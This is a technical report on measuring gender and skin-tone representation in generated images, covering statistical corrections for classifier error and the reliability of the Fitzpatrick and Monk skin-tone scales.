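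The formula can return impossible values when a generator draws almost nobody from one class. If ResNet-18 labelled 1 percent of a generator's firefighters as women, the corrected share would be −0.8 percent. Lee and colleagues set negative values to zero. The auditor should also conclude that everyone labelled as a woman in the sample could be a man.

### Does the error undermine published improvements?

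Teo and colleagues' smallest error for the two face generators was 4.98 percent. They compare it with the gains of 2.35, 0.75 and 0.32 percent that three papers reported for methods of making generators fairer. The comparison suggests that classifier error could obscure gains of this size.

The formula is more reassuring, at least for the larger gains. If a classifier has the same class accuracies on two generators, the measured difference between them equals the true difference multiplied by a0 + a1 − 1. ResNet-18 would therefore understate a real improvement by 7 percent but could not reverse it. Teo and colleagues' re-test of importance weighting, a method that gives more weight to training pictures that resemble a balanced reference set, is consistent with this. The method cut the share of women from 72.7 to 68.0 percent by the raw labels, a drop of 4.7 points, and from 73.8 to 69.0 percent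 after correction, a drop of 4.8 points.

The smallest of the three gains, a fall from 57.57 to 57.43 percent in the larger group's share, is more doubtful. The measured share would fall by the same amount if both generators drew that group equally often but the classifier recognised it a quarter of a percentage point less often in the second generator's pictures.

### What the correction costs in precision

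Dividing by a0 + a1 − 1 also widens the margin of error. ResNet-18's uncorrected 95 percent interval for StyleGAN2 ran from 60.2 to 61.8 percent, which excludes the true share. The corrected interval runs from 62.9 to 64.6 percent and includes it, but is about 8 percent wider because the divisor is 0.93. For VGG-16, the divisor is 0.72 and the interval grows by 39 percent. If a classifier guesses at random, the divisor is zero and no correction is possible.

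CLEAM's interval treats the class accuracies as exactly known. In practice an auditor estimates them from a limited number of hand-labelled pictures, and Lee and colleagues include that uncertainty. If m is the measured share among n pictures, and the auditor estimated the accuracies from n0 women and n1 men, the variance of the corrected share is approximately:

[m(1 − m)/n + p²·a0(1 − a0)/n0 + (1 − p)²·a1(1 − a1)/n1] / (a0 + a1 − 1)²

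The generated doctors from the start of this report show how much the last two terms in the brackets can matter. Viewers labelled 30 of them as women and 62 as men, and the classifier agreed on 21 of the women and 60 of the men. Suppose it now labels 1,000 more doctors, 25 percent of them as women. The corrected share is 32.6 percent. Its margin of error would be 4.0 points if the class accuracies were known exactly, but it is 10.0 points because they were estimated from only 92 pictures. The 92 hand labels alone also give 32.6 percent, with a margin of 9.6 points, so the extra 1,000 pictures have not improved the estimate.

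Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction works better than counting the hand labels alone, assuming an unlimited supply of pictures for the classifier. If the generator is evenly balanced and the classifier is equally accurate for both classes, the correction is better when the classifier is right more than about 85 percent of the time. At 95 percent accuracy, the correction is better for any true share between about 6 and 94 percent. Good gender classifiers meet this condition on clear faces. The doctors' classifier, which recognises only 70 percent of women, is close to the limit.

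### More than two classes

The same reasoning extends to attributes with more than two classes, such as race or age group. The auditor writes the confusion matrix as proportions, with one column for each true class showing how often pictures in that class receive each label. Multiplying this matrix by the true shares gives the measured shares, so multiplying the inverse matrix by the measured shares gives the true shares. Teo and colleagues described this method for three classes but tested it only on attributes with two.

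The errors grow quickly when a classifier confuses two of the classes. Suppose it labels people whom viewers see as White, Latino and Black as follows:

| Classifier's label | White | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 40% | 0% |
| Latino | 10% | 55% | 5% |
| Black | 0% | 5% | 95% |

If the true shares are 50, 30 and 20 percent, the classifier reports 57, 22.5 and 20.5 percent. The inverse matrix recovers the true shares exactly. But if chance moves two points from the measured White share to the measured Latino share, the corrected Latino share rises by 4.4 points. If the classifier treated White and Latino people identically, their columns would match, the matrix would have no inverse, and the auditor could recover only their combined share.

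### When error rates differ between generators

Suppose two generators both draw 40 percent women. One produces images like studio photographs, and the classifier recognises 95 percent of the women in them. The other has a painterly style, and the classifier recognises only 80 percent of its women. It recognises 98 percent of the men in both. The measured shares are:

- 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 39.2 percent for the photographic style
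- 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 33.2 percent for the painterly style

An auditor would report a six-point difference where none exists. This error is as large as the rise Google reported in the feminine share between Imagen 2 and Imagen 3.

Correcting both generators' shares with the same class accuracies widens the false gap. If the auditor uses the average accuracy for women, 87.5 percent, the corrected shares are 43.5 and 36.5 percent, and the gap grows from six points to seven. With 1,000 pictures from each generator, the raw gap has a margin of error of about 4.2 points, so it would be statistically significant in a standard test.

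*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same failure when a language model grades other models' answers. In one test, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but the raw grades from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction with one shared set of error rates widened the apparent gap to 33.0 points, with a 95 percent interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The judge was very poor at this task, with a Youden's J (a0 + a1 − 1) of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, compared with 0.93 for ResNet-18 on gender. The bias from shared error rates grows as J shrinks, so it should be much smaller in an image audit with a good classifier.

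Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. In the two-generator example they are 0.93 and 0.78, a difference that would alert an auditor to the problem. Fiedler acknowledges that a small difference does not guarantee that the measured shares are comparable. Suppose a classifier recognises 95 percent of women and 85 percent of men in one style, and 85 percent of women and 95 percent of men in another. J is 0.80 for both styles. If two generators, one in each style, both draw 40 percent women, the classifier would measure 47 percent for the first and 37 percent for the second. An auditor should therefore compare the accuracy for women and the accuracy for men separately.

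Small labelled samples may miss such differences. If the auditor labels 100 pictures from each of the two original generators, about 40 in each set show women. The estimated 15-point gap in recognising women would then have a margin of error of about 14 points, so the auditor would only just detect a difference large enough to produce the whole false result.

The problem also arises within one generator. A classifier may recognise women less often among surgeons in masks than among teachers. Correcting with class accuracies averaged over all prompts can then give a correct overall share but wrong shares for both professions.

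### Do error rates from photographs carry over?

CLEAM takes its class accuracies from real photographs, which already have labels. Teo and colleagues compared these accuracies with those on their hand-labelled generated images, and the two sets were within about two percentage points. ResNet-18 correctly classified 94.7 percent of women and 98.3 percent of men in photographs, and 94.0 and 98.4 percent in StyleGAN2's faces. With the accuracies from StyleGAN2's faces, the formula gives 64.3 percent women instead of 63.8.

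The published figures for StyleSwin are less consistent. ResNet-18 classifies StyleSwin's faces with 95.7 percent accuracy for women and 96.6 percent for men, which implies a measured share of about 64 percent women, but the paper reports 62.0 percent. This gap of about two percentage points is as large as the differences the check was meant to detect.

The conditions were also unusually favourable. StyleGAN2, StyleSwin and the classifiers were all trained on CelebA-HQ photographs. The Stable Diffusion prompts all began with "A photo with the face of", so they produced portraits. Most audits use prompts for occupations or activities, which produce smaller faces, hats, odd angles and other styles. Teo and colleagues warn that a large mismatch between the photographs and the generated images would make the correction inaccurate.

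Correcting a measured share with accuracies from a different set of images can increase the error. CLIP recognised 99.8 percent of the women in CelebA-HQ, a set of photographs, but only 90.2 percent of those in Lyu and colleagues' generated pictures. It recognised 97.5 percent of the men in both. The two studies may have used different versions of CLIP. Women appear in 44.5 percent of the usable pictures from Dreamlike, one of Lyu and colleagues' three generators. If CLIP is as accurate on Dreamlike as on their whole set, it would report 41.5 percent. Correcting that figure with the CelebA-HQ accuracies would lower it to 40.1 percent, further from the true share.

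### The comparison with black-box shift estimation

Teo and colleagues also compared CLEAM with black-box shift estimation, a machine-learning method that uses a classifier's confusion matrix to estimate how common each class has become. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proposed the method for situations such as a pneumonia outbreak, in which more patients have the disease but X-rays of pneumonia look the same as before.

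Teo and colleagues report that the older method did much worse than CLEAM. It estimated the share of women in StyleGAN2's faces at 62.1 percent, compared with 63.8 percent from CLEAM and 64.2 percent from hand labels. They suggest that the older method relies on a strong assumption that the pictures within each class look the same in both datasets, while CLEAM works whatever the cause of the classifier's errors.

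This explanation is hard to accept because the two methods use the same equation. Lipton and colleagues need their assumption only to show that the classifier's error rates stay the same in the new data. CLEAM also assumes this when it applies accuracies from photographs to generated faces. Lipton and colleagues first compute a weight for each class, its new share divided by its old one, and then multiply by the old share. Teo and colleagues' validation photographs were half women and half men. With ResNet-18's figures, the weight for women is 1.275, and multiplying it by the old share of one half gives 63.8 percent, the same as CLEAM's answer.

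The difference probably comes from how Teo and colleagues ran the comparison. They write that they put the weights into CLEAM's formula in place of the class accuracies, but a weight of 1.275 is a ratio of shares and cannot be used as an accuracy. The substitution also doesn't explain the published result of 62.1 percent women, because it would give 33.5 percent. The comparison is therefore no reason to prefer CLEAM.

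Teo and colleagues also tried the second half of Lipton and colleagues' method, retraining the classifier with the new weights. With the retrained classifier, the measured share of women was 60.9 percent, almost the same as before. This result is easier to believe, because a retrained classifier still makes errors and its raw share still needs correcting.

### Hand-labelling a sample of the audited images

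An auditor can avoid borrowed error rates by hand-labelling a random sample of the images under audit. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to combine such a sample with a larger set of machine labels. The auditor adjusts the classifier's share on the large set by its average error on the hand-labelled sample. Among the 92 doctors, the classifier found 23 women and viewers found 30, so the classifier's share was 7.6 points too low. Adding 7.6 points to the 25 percent it reported for the 1,000 further doctors gives 32.6 percent. The method requires no assumption about how or why the classifier errs, provided that the hand-labelled images are a random sample.

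If the classifier is poor, the adjustment can add more noise than the extra pictures remove, and the hand labels alone would give a better estimate. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the classifier less weight when its labels are less informative. The estimate is the hand-labelled share plus the weight times the difference between the classifier's shares on the two sets. For the doctors, the best weight is about 0.72.

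Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods with the Rogan-Gladen correction. They proved that prediction-powered inference gives a smaller variance in large samples when the labelled pictures are a random sample, and that the weighted version is as precise as any method can be for a two-way label. Their variance formulas give these results for the doctors:

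| Method | Share of women | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, 1,000 pictures | 25.0% | ±2.7 points |
| Hand labels alone, 92 pictures | 32.6% | ±9.6 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 32.6% | ±10.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 32.6% | ±7.4 points |
| PPI++ | 32.6% | ±6.9 points |

Without the classifier, the auditor would need about 176 hand labels to reach a margin of 6.9 points, 84 more than with it.

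Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction, because labelled sets are often not random samples. Suppose the auditor had tested the classifier on an older set that was half women. The measured share of women in that set would be 13.4 points too low, because the classifier makes most of its mistakes on women. Prediction-powered inference would add those 13.4 points to the audit's measured 25 percent, giving 38.4 percent, which is almost six points too high. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 32.6 percent, because it uses the classifier's accuracy on each class, which doesn't depend on the mix of women and men. Prediction-powered inference is therefore better when the labels come from a random sample of the audited images. Rogan-Gladen is safer when they come from elsewhere, but only if the classifier is as accurate on each class in the audited images as it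 was in the labelled set.

Auditors who compare generators need a random sample from each. In the example where both generators draw 40 percent women, suppose the auditor hand-labels 100 pictures per generator and runs the classifier on 1,000 more. Prediction-powered inference would, on average, correctly find no difference, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The raw comparison had a smaller margin, 4.2 points, but wrongly showed a gap of 6 points.

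### Tests and reporting

In *Fairness is in the details*, Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) build the classifier's errors into a test of whether a set of images departs from equal shares. They start from accuracy rates of 97 percent for pictures labelled as men and 95 percent for those labelled as women, so they flip a random 3 percent of the "man" labels and 5 percent of the "woman" labels. They then run an ordinary statistical test, repeat the whole procedure many times and take the median result. They applied this method to 10,000 synthetic faces from a commercial collection and 1,500 celebrity photographs.

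The flipping rates have to be the error rates for each label, such as the share of "woman" labels that are wrong. For the doctors, 2 of 23 "woman" labels and 9 of 69 "man" labels are wrong, and flipping at those rates raises the expected share of women from 25 percent to the correct 32.6 percent. An auditor who used the class accuracies by mistake would flip 30 percent of the "woman" labels and 3 percent of the "man" labels, lowering the share to about 20 percent. The correct rates change with the mix of women and men, so they too should come from a random sample of the audited images.

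Researchers who use language models as judges have begun to report corrected figures in full. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. The researchers labelled 164 pairs by hand. The model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to its labels. To compute the intervals, they repeatedly resampled whole papers and redrew the model's error rates. Image auditors could resample whole prompts in the same way, since they learn less about a generator from 20 pictures of a plumber than from 20 pictures from different prompts. The researchers also state that their correction assumes constant error rates across all 65,704 pairs.

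Fiedler proposes a checklist for such reports, and most of it would suit an image audit. Auditors would say whether a share is raw or corrected, give both class accuracies with their intervals, and state whether each generator had its own labelled sample. If the class accuracies are low or differ between generators, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

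## The Fitzpatrick scale as a label for images

Correcting a share for classifier error requires reference labels, and most viewers agree on these labels for gender. For skin tone, many auditors take their labels from the Fitzpatrick scale, a set of six skin types that dermatologists use to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. Generated people have no history of sun exposure, so an auditor who assigns one a Fitzpatrick type is judging how light or dark the skin looks.

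### From sunburn to colour

Thomas Fitzpatrick, a Harvard dermatologist, devised the scale in 1975 to choose doses of ultraviolet light for patients with psoriasis. Doctors had based doses on hair and eye colour, and some fair-skinned patients reacted badly. Sommers, Fargo and colleagues (2019), in *Are the Fitzpatrick Skin Phototypes Valid for Cancer Risk Assessment*, describe how Fitzpatrick added a question about the skin's response to 45 to 60 minutes of noon sun in a Boston summer. People of type I burned and peeled easily, those of type IV tanned well without burning, and types II and III fell in between. In the late 1980s Fitzpatrick added type V for brown skin and type VI for black skin.

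The table shows the 1988 definitions beside colour words from recent image research, both as listed by Groh, Harris and colleagues (2022) in *Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations by Experts*. The last column comes from Sommers and colleagues, who asked 446 women in Philadelphia and San Juan to choose their own type, then measured the lightness of the skin on the inner upper arm. Lightness (L*) runs from 0 for black to 100 for white.

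| Type | Colour in 1988 | Burns | Tans | Recent colour word | Average lightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | White | Yes | No | Pale white | 68.0 |
| II | White | Yes | Minimally | White | 65.1 |
| III | White | Yes | Yes | Beige | 60.3 |
| IV | White | No | Yes | Brown | 57.3 |
| V | Brown | No | Yes | Dark brown | 51.1 |
| VI | Black | No | Yes | Black | 42.8 |

The 1988 definitions distinguish types I to IV only by their reaction to the sun, and types IV to VI only by colour. Later users added colour differences among types I to IV, and type IV went from "white" to "brown". Some definitions now also include ancestry. The dermatologist who labelled faces for *Artificial Intelligence Predicts Fitzpatrick Skin Type, Pigmentation, Redness, and Wrinkle Severity* (2025) used a list that describes type I as a "Celtic" type and type III as including dark-skinned Europeans.

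Average skin lightness falls steadily from type I to type VI, but neighbouring types overlap heavily. Most image audits divide "lighter" from "darker" skin between types III and IV, whose averages differ by only 3 points. The standard deviations within these two types are 8.5 and 10.1 points, respectively. If lightness is roughly normally distributed within each type, a randomly chosen woman of type IV would have lighter skin than a randomly chosen woman of type III about 41 percent of the time.

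The scale also separates darker skin tones poorly. The correlation between type and lightness was −0.77 across all the women but only −0.23 among Black women, 71 percent of whom chose type VI.

### Gender Shades

The scale became common in computer vision after *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) used it to test whether commercial gender classifiers worked equally well on light and dark skin. Existing face datasets contained few darker-skinned women, so Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They and a third annotator labelled gender and skin type, and a surgical dermatologist gave the definitive skin type. The study counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker.

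They ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, Face++ and IBM in April and May 2017. These are the percentages that each service misclassified:

| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The paper defines these error rates as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of "woman" labels that were wrong. The figures instead match one minus the class accuracy, which is the share of women whom the service labelled as men. In the South African portraits, Microsoft's service misclassified no men, so every "woman" label it gave was right, yet the paper lists an error rate of 23.8 percent for darker women.

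Buolamwini and Gebru called the skin categories "fairly coarse" and noted that three of the six can apply to people perceived as White. They merged the types into two groups to reduce the effect of labels that were off by one type, but confusing types III and IV would still put a person in the wrong group. The choice of countries helped more, because few of the members of parliament were near that boundary. Of those from the African countries, 86.2 percent had darker skin, compared with 3.1 percent of those from the European countries. Random errors in the skin labels would also have mixed the two groups and made the gap look smaller than it was.

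The study found that three widely sold services made errors on between a fifth and a third of darker-skinned women in good portraits and almost none on lighter-skinned men, but it did not establish that skin colour caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that face shape or ways of presenting gender might differ between the groups and be rarer in the training data. In a follow-up, Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin tone may not be the driving factor, according to Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer (2021) in *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications*. In related work on face recognition, Lu and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell as skin got darker, but type VI, the darkest, did not have the worst result.

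Few outsiders can now recheck the skin labels. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* explains that the group no longer distributes the portraits because European data protection law covers many of them. The group released the services' original outputs instead.

Errors like these would distort an audit of generated images. Suppose two generators both draw 50 percent women, but one draws only lighter-skinned people and the other only darker-skinned people. With its 2017 error rates, IBM's service would report 47 percent women for the first and 39 percent for the second.

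### Self-reports, photographs and instrument readings

*Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) tested the scale against a physical measurement. The study took place at a biometrics laboratory in Maryland with 345 volunteers, 181 of whom identified as Black and 164 as White. Each volunteer chose a skin type on a paper survey, and staff measured the colour of both cheeks with a calibrated meter. The researchers also had photographs of each person from nine devices on the test day and from other devices over the previous one to five years.

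The photographs were a poor guide to a person's skin tone. All were taken in the same room under standard office lighting, yet the lightness computed for one person varied by 38 or 39 points on average from picture to picture. The average Black and White volunteers differed by only 13 points. The correlation between the computed lightness and the colour meter's readings was 0.45 for the mixed photographs. It rose to 0.78 for photographs from a single day after an adjustment for each camera, and to 0.92 for a single camera with a correction based on a grey background.

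Self-reported skin type also predicted measured lightness poorly. Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, was 0.51 between skin type and lightness and 0.68 between race and lightness. Whether someone identified as Black or White was therefore a better predictor of their skin's lightness than which of six skin types they had chosen. Within each racial group, tau for skin type fell to 0.23. Comparing race with skin type in this sample favours race somewhat, because the sample contained only two racial groups and their average lightness clearly differed.

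Howard and colleagues say of the Fitzpatrick scale, "Don't use this measure to evaluate computer vision applications". They add that a type assigned from a photograph isn't a Fitzpatrick type, because nobody has asked the person about sunburn. Groh and colleagues call such a label an "estimated" type, to distinguish it from the "clinical" type that a doctor records in person.

Of their two results, the one about cameras matters more for generated images. The weakness of self-reports has no direct effect on an audit, because nobody can ask a generated person about sunburn. But a generator that puts one profession in a bright office and another in a dim kitchen may change the average pixel colour of the face without changing how dark viewers judge the person's skin to be, because viewers can allow for lighting to some extent.

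### How far raters agree

Krishnapriya and colleagues had three people assign Fitzpatrick types to two sets of almost 1,000 mugshots, all of African-American men. The raters all agreed on about a third of the pictures and chose three different types for about 5 percent. Showing them an example face for each type did not make them more consistent. Correcting the colours using the grey background in the pictures helped only a little. After the correction, every pair of raters was within one type of each other on at least 89 percent of pictures.

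The researchers also computed the individual typology angle (ITA), an index of skin colour, from the corrected pixels and converted it to a type. The result matched the raters' consensus on about 55 percent of pictures and came within one type on about 97 percent. These figures overstate how well the method works. The published conversion thresholds did not separate the types well, so the researchers set new ones to suit these same pictures. Agreement within one type is also easy to reach when the people in the pictures have similar skin. Two raters who chose at random among three neighbouring types would agree that closely 78 percent of the time.

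Groh and colleagues used a wider range of skin tones. Three dermatologists independently rated 320 textbook pictures of skin conditions. Paid crowds from two labelling companies and an algorithm based on ITA rated the same pictures. The table compares each method with the individual dermatologists.

| Method | Same type | Within one type | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another dermatologist | 50–55% | 92–94% | 0.84–0.86 |
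| Scale AI crowd | 48–58% | 91–94% | 0.86–0.88 |
| Centaur Labs crowd | 38–43% | 79–88% | 0.83–0.88 |
| Algorithm | 27–40% | 69–76% | 0.52–0.57 |

Groh and colleagues conclude that crowds can replace dermatologists for most pictures but the algorithm cannot. They make an exception for pictures on which the two crowds differ by more than one type, about 9 percent of a larger collection. On a sample of these, the dermatologists' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.59 to 0.66.

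An auditor usually reports the share of images showing darker skin, so the important errors are those that cross the line between types III and IV. In Groh and colleagues' confusion matrices, the first two dermatologists both rated 311 pictures and put 36 of them, or 12 percent, on opposite sides of that line. The first rated 33 percent of these pictures as showing darker skin, and the second rated 39 percent that way.

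The algorithm disagreed more often with the first dermatologist about whether skin was lighter or darker. It agreed on 70 percent of the pictures that the dermatologist rated as darker and 78 percent of those rated as lighter. It might do better on generated faces, because the diseased skin and odd close-ups in these pictures make the task harder, but generated pictures lack the uniform grey background that helped Krishnapriya and colleagues.

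Type IV seems especially hard to recognise. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (Weir, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared crowd labels for close-up skin pictures with the types that dermatologists had assigned in a clinic using a sunburn questionnaire. The crowd matched 79.6 percent of the type VI labels but 36.1 percent of the type IV labels.

### Bloomberg's audit of Stable Diffusion

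Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) applied the scale to generated images and reached a large audience. Its journalists used Stable Diffusion to make 300 pictures each for seven high-paying jobs, seven low-paying jobs, and "inmate", "drug dealer" and "terrorist". They labelled gender by hand in all 5,100 pictures because automatic tools often misgender women of colour. For skin they used software, which averaged the colour of the facial skin and assigned it to one of the six Fitzpatrick types. They counted types 1 to 3 as lighter and 4 to 6 as darker. The text of the article gives no accuracy figure for these skin labels.

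The journalists concluded that Stable Diffusion exaggerates real disparities. In its images, lighter-skinned people dominated every high-paying job and made up more than 80 percent of the CEOs and lawyers. Darker-skinned people made up 70 percent of the fast-food workers, 68 percent of the social workers and more than 80 percent of the inmates.

Groh and colleagues' error rates can't simply be applied to Bloomberg's figures. An algorithm that correctly classified 70 percent of darker faces and 78 percent of lighter faces on every prompt would always label between 22 and 70 percent of faces as darker. Bloomberg's results include shares both below and above that range. Either its method worked better on generated faces, or its errors differed between prompts.

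The gap of more than 60 points between CEOs and inmates would remain if the software rated every face one type too dark, because that error would raise both shares. To create the gap, the software would have to rate CEOs too light and inmates too dark. Lighting could cause such errors if Stable Diffusion draws bright offices and dim prisons. It may account for part of the gap but is unlikely to account for all of it.

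The claim that most fast-food workers had darker skin is less secure because it depends on how many of the faces were type 4, which the article's text does not give. In Groh and colleagues' study, the second dermatologist placed 44 pictures in type 4, and the first placed half of those in type 2 or 3. If, for example, type 4 faces made up 40 of the 70 percentage points and half of them were really type 3, the darker share would fall to 50 percent, which is not a majority.

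Counts of a single skin type are even less reliable. Bloomberg reports that "judge" was the only high-paying job with more than one picture of a woman with the darkest skin type, type VI. In Groh and colleagues' data, of the 30 pictures that the second dermatologist labeled type VI, the first labeled 17 type V. Mislabeling a few pictures by one type could therefore change which jobs have pictures of women with type VI skin. The gender findings don't depend on the skin labels. Women made up about 3 percent of the pictures of judges, compared with 34 percent of US judges.

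Bloomberg also compared skin tone with workers' race, while warning that the two are not equivalent. In the Stable Diffusion images, 70 percent of fast-food workers had darker skin, while 70 percent of real fast-food workers are White. These figures would measure different things even if every skin-tone label were correct. Among Sommers and colleagues' participants, about 16 percent of White women and 84 percent of Black women chose types IV to VI. If the same held for a workforce that was 70 percent White and 30 percent Black, about 37 percent would count as darker-skinned, rather than 30 percent. Stable Diffusion's 70 percent would still be far too high.

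Bloomberg's conclusion about CEOs changes more. It judged the generator "not too far off" because more than 80 percent of real CEOs are White and more than 80 percent of the generated ones had lighter skin. On the same assumptions, only about 70 percent of a workforce that was 80 percent White and 20 percent Black would have lighter skin, so the generated CEOs would be too light. These conversions are rough because they apply women's self-reported skin types to labels computed from pictures.

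### The case for keeping the scale

Dermatologists know the scale well, and Buolamwini and Gebru defend it as a scientifically based starting point for audits. They also give good reasons to label pictures by skin type rather than race. Skin tone varies widely within a racial group, and racial categories differ between countries and change over time. Howard and colleagues found that race predicted skin lightness better than Fitzpatrick type did, but they used self-reported race, which does not exist for generated people.

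Human raters can use the scale for broad contrasts. The first two dermatologists in Groh and colleagues' study never disagreed so widely that one rated a picture as type I or II and the other rated it as type V or VI. Lester and colleagues, dermatology researchers whom Krishnapriya and colleagues quote, think lighting could shift a label by one or two types but is unlikely on its own to make types V and VI look like types I to III. Software can't be relied on for the same contrasts. The algorithm in Groh and colleagues' study assigned type V or VI to 14 of the 110 pictures that the first dermatologist rated as type I or II.

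Auditors can also use a shared scale to compare their results with earlier ones, but only if the types were assigned and grouped in the same way both times. *SkinCon* (2023), a dataset of skin disease pictures, groups the types in pairs. *Skin Tone Analysis for Representation in Educational Materials (STAR-ED) using machine learning* separates types I to IV from types V and VI. By the first dermatologist's ratings, 33 percent of Groh and colleagues' pictures show darker skin if type IV is included, and 18 percent if it is not. If auditors publish the share of every type, readers can regroup the results.

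Auditors repeating an older audit by the same method have a reason to keep the Fitzpatrick scale, since it lets them compare results. The case for using it in a new audit of generated images is weaker, because auditors can choose a scale made for visible colour, such as the ten-step Monk Skin Tone scale. When Weir and colleagues measured patients' skin with a colour meter, the Fitzpatrick types overlapped more in colour than the Monk steps did.

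## The Monk scale and how far its raters agree

The Monk Skin Tone scale has ten steps, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). Each step is a colour sample, and a rater picks the sample closest to the skin in the picture. Google publishes the samples as shaded spheres for people who label images and as flat swatches for researchers who need exact colour values.

### Ten steps from research on colorism

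Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist, studies colorism, unequal treatment based on how dark a person's skin is. In *The Unceasing Significance of Colorism*, Monk (2021) argues that comparisons between Black and White Americans obscure long-standing inequality by skin tone within each group. His fieldwork in the United States and Brazil informed the choice of colours for the scale, according to the Harvard Gazette (2022). He limited the scale to ten colours because a longer one would cause problems for annotators.

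Google had largely relied on the Fitzpatrick scale for its photo software until it released Monk's scale in May 2022. Xango Eyeé, a product manager, explained the change in Google's *A closer look at the research*, saying that a company doesn't know how well its models work on darker skin if it tests them with a scale that leaves out most darker-skinned people. Google decided against the simplest way to build a new scale, spacing colour values evenly from light to dark brown, because that method doesn't account for how colorism has affected different communities.

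Heldreth, Monk and colleagues (2024), in *Which Skin Tone Measures Are the Most Inclusive?*, asked 2,214 people in the United States to compare three scales: Fitzpatrick's six types, Monk's ten steps and the 40 shades of the makeup brand Fenty Beauty. Respondents, especially women, people of colour and people with darker skin, found the Fitzpatrick scale the least inclusive. Ratings of the Monk and Fenty scales did not differ in a statistically meaningful way. The team included Monk, who invented the ten-step scale, and several Google employees. Their result suggests that ten steps are enough for people to place themselves on the scale, but an audit needs raters to place strangers from pictures.

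### Photographers, crowds and the MST-E pictures

Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, tested how well people rate skin tone on the Monk scale. They built MST-E, a set of 1,515 pictures and 31 videos of 19 people who together cover all ten steps of the scale. Each person posed within a four-hour period, in good and bad light, with different expressions and sometimes a face mask. Monk, who created the scale, chose the picture that best showed each person's skin tone and approved its reference label.

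The researchers first recruited five professional photographers in India and five in the United States. They chose photographers over dermatologists because, in a pilot, dermatologists tended to estimate the skin under people's clothes, while photographers judged the skin in the picture and allowed for the lighting. Only the photographers' approach makes sense for a generated person. The median label was within one step of Monk's for 88.9 percent of pictures among the photographers in India and 83.4 percent among those in the United States.

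Monk placed one person at step 6, but the Indian photographers tended to choose steps 3 to 5 for that person and the American photographers steps 5 to 7. *Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026) counts steps 6 to 10 as dark in its audit of generated portraits, so whether this person counts as dark could depend on where the raters live. However, the photographers' labels alone are weak evidence of a regional pattern, because they differed significantly between the two groups on 3 of 36 pictures, and chance would produce about two such differences.

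In a larger test, five trained annotators in each of India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana labelled every picture. Annotators within a country agreed closely, but the countries differed from one another by more than chance would explain. The median of all 25 labels was within one step of Monk's own label for 18 of the 19 people. The average distance was 0.78 steps, though, so the median probably matched Monk's label exactly for no more than about a third of the people.

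Schumann and colleagues recommend ten raters per picture, two from each of five regions, when image quality is unknown. They spent about $780,000 on crowd labels, including labels for 86,809 faces from a public photo collection, or roughly 35 cents per label. At that rate, ten labels for each of 1,000 generated faces would cost about $3,500.

*Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) reviewed 50 computer vision papers that used skin tone labels. Only nine described the labelling in detail, analysed the uncertainty and reported how many people had each skin tone.

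They also ran an experiment in which 165 annotators in the United States marked a range on a continuous bar above either the Fitzpatrick or the Monk colours. The choice of scale made no significant difference to how far annotators agreed, so replacing Fitzpatrick with Monk may not make labels more consistent. However, the experiment used only 23 pictures and could have missed a modest effect. Annotators tended to mark narrower ranges when the colours ran from dark to light rather than light to dark.

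The annotators agreed more on portraits than on pictures of skin conditions that did not show a whole face. A face gives more context, but it also lets annotators infer race. If they use race to choose a skin tone, they will agree more often without measuring skin tone any better.

### How 38.8 percent agreement gives an alpha of 0.935

*Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest open set of faces with Monk labels, 42,313 photographs of 3,564 people drawn from public face datasets. One annotator gave each person a single step on the scale for all their photographs. Annotators had a ten-page protocol with instructions to ignore race and lighting and judge only the visible skin tone. Two more annotators then labelled 1,000 of the people, 100 from each step.

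The annotators chose exactly the same step 38.8 percent of the time. Their off-by-one accuracy, the share of labels on the same step or the one next to it, was 88 percent. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.935. The low exact agreement and the very high alpha are compatible because alpha takes account of how far apart the labels are:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

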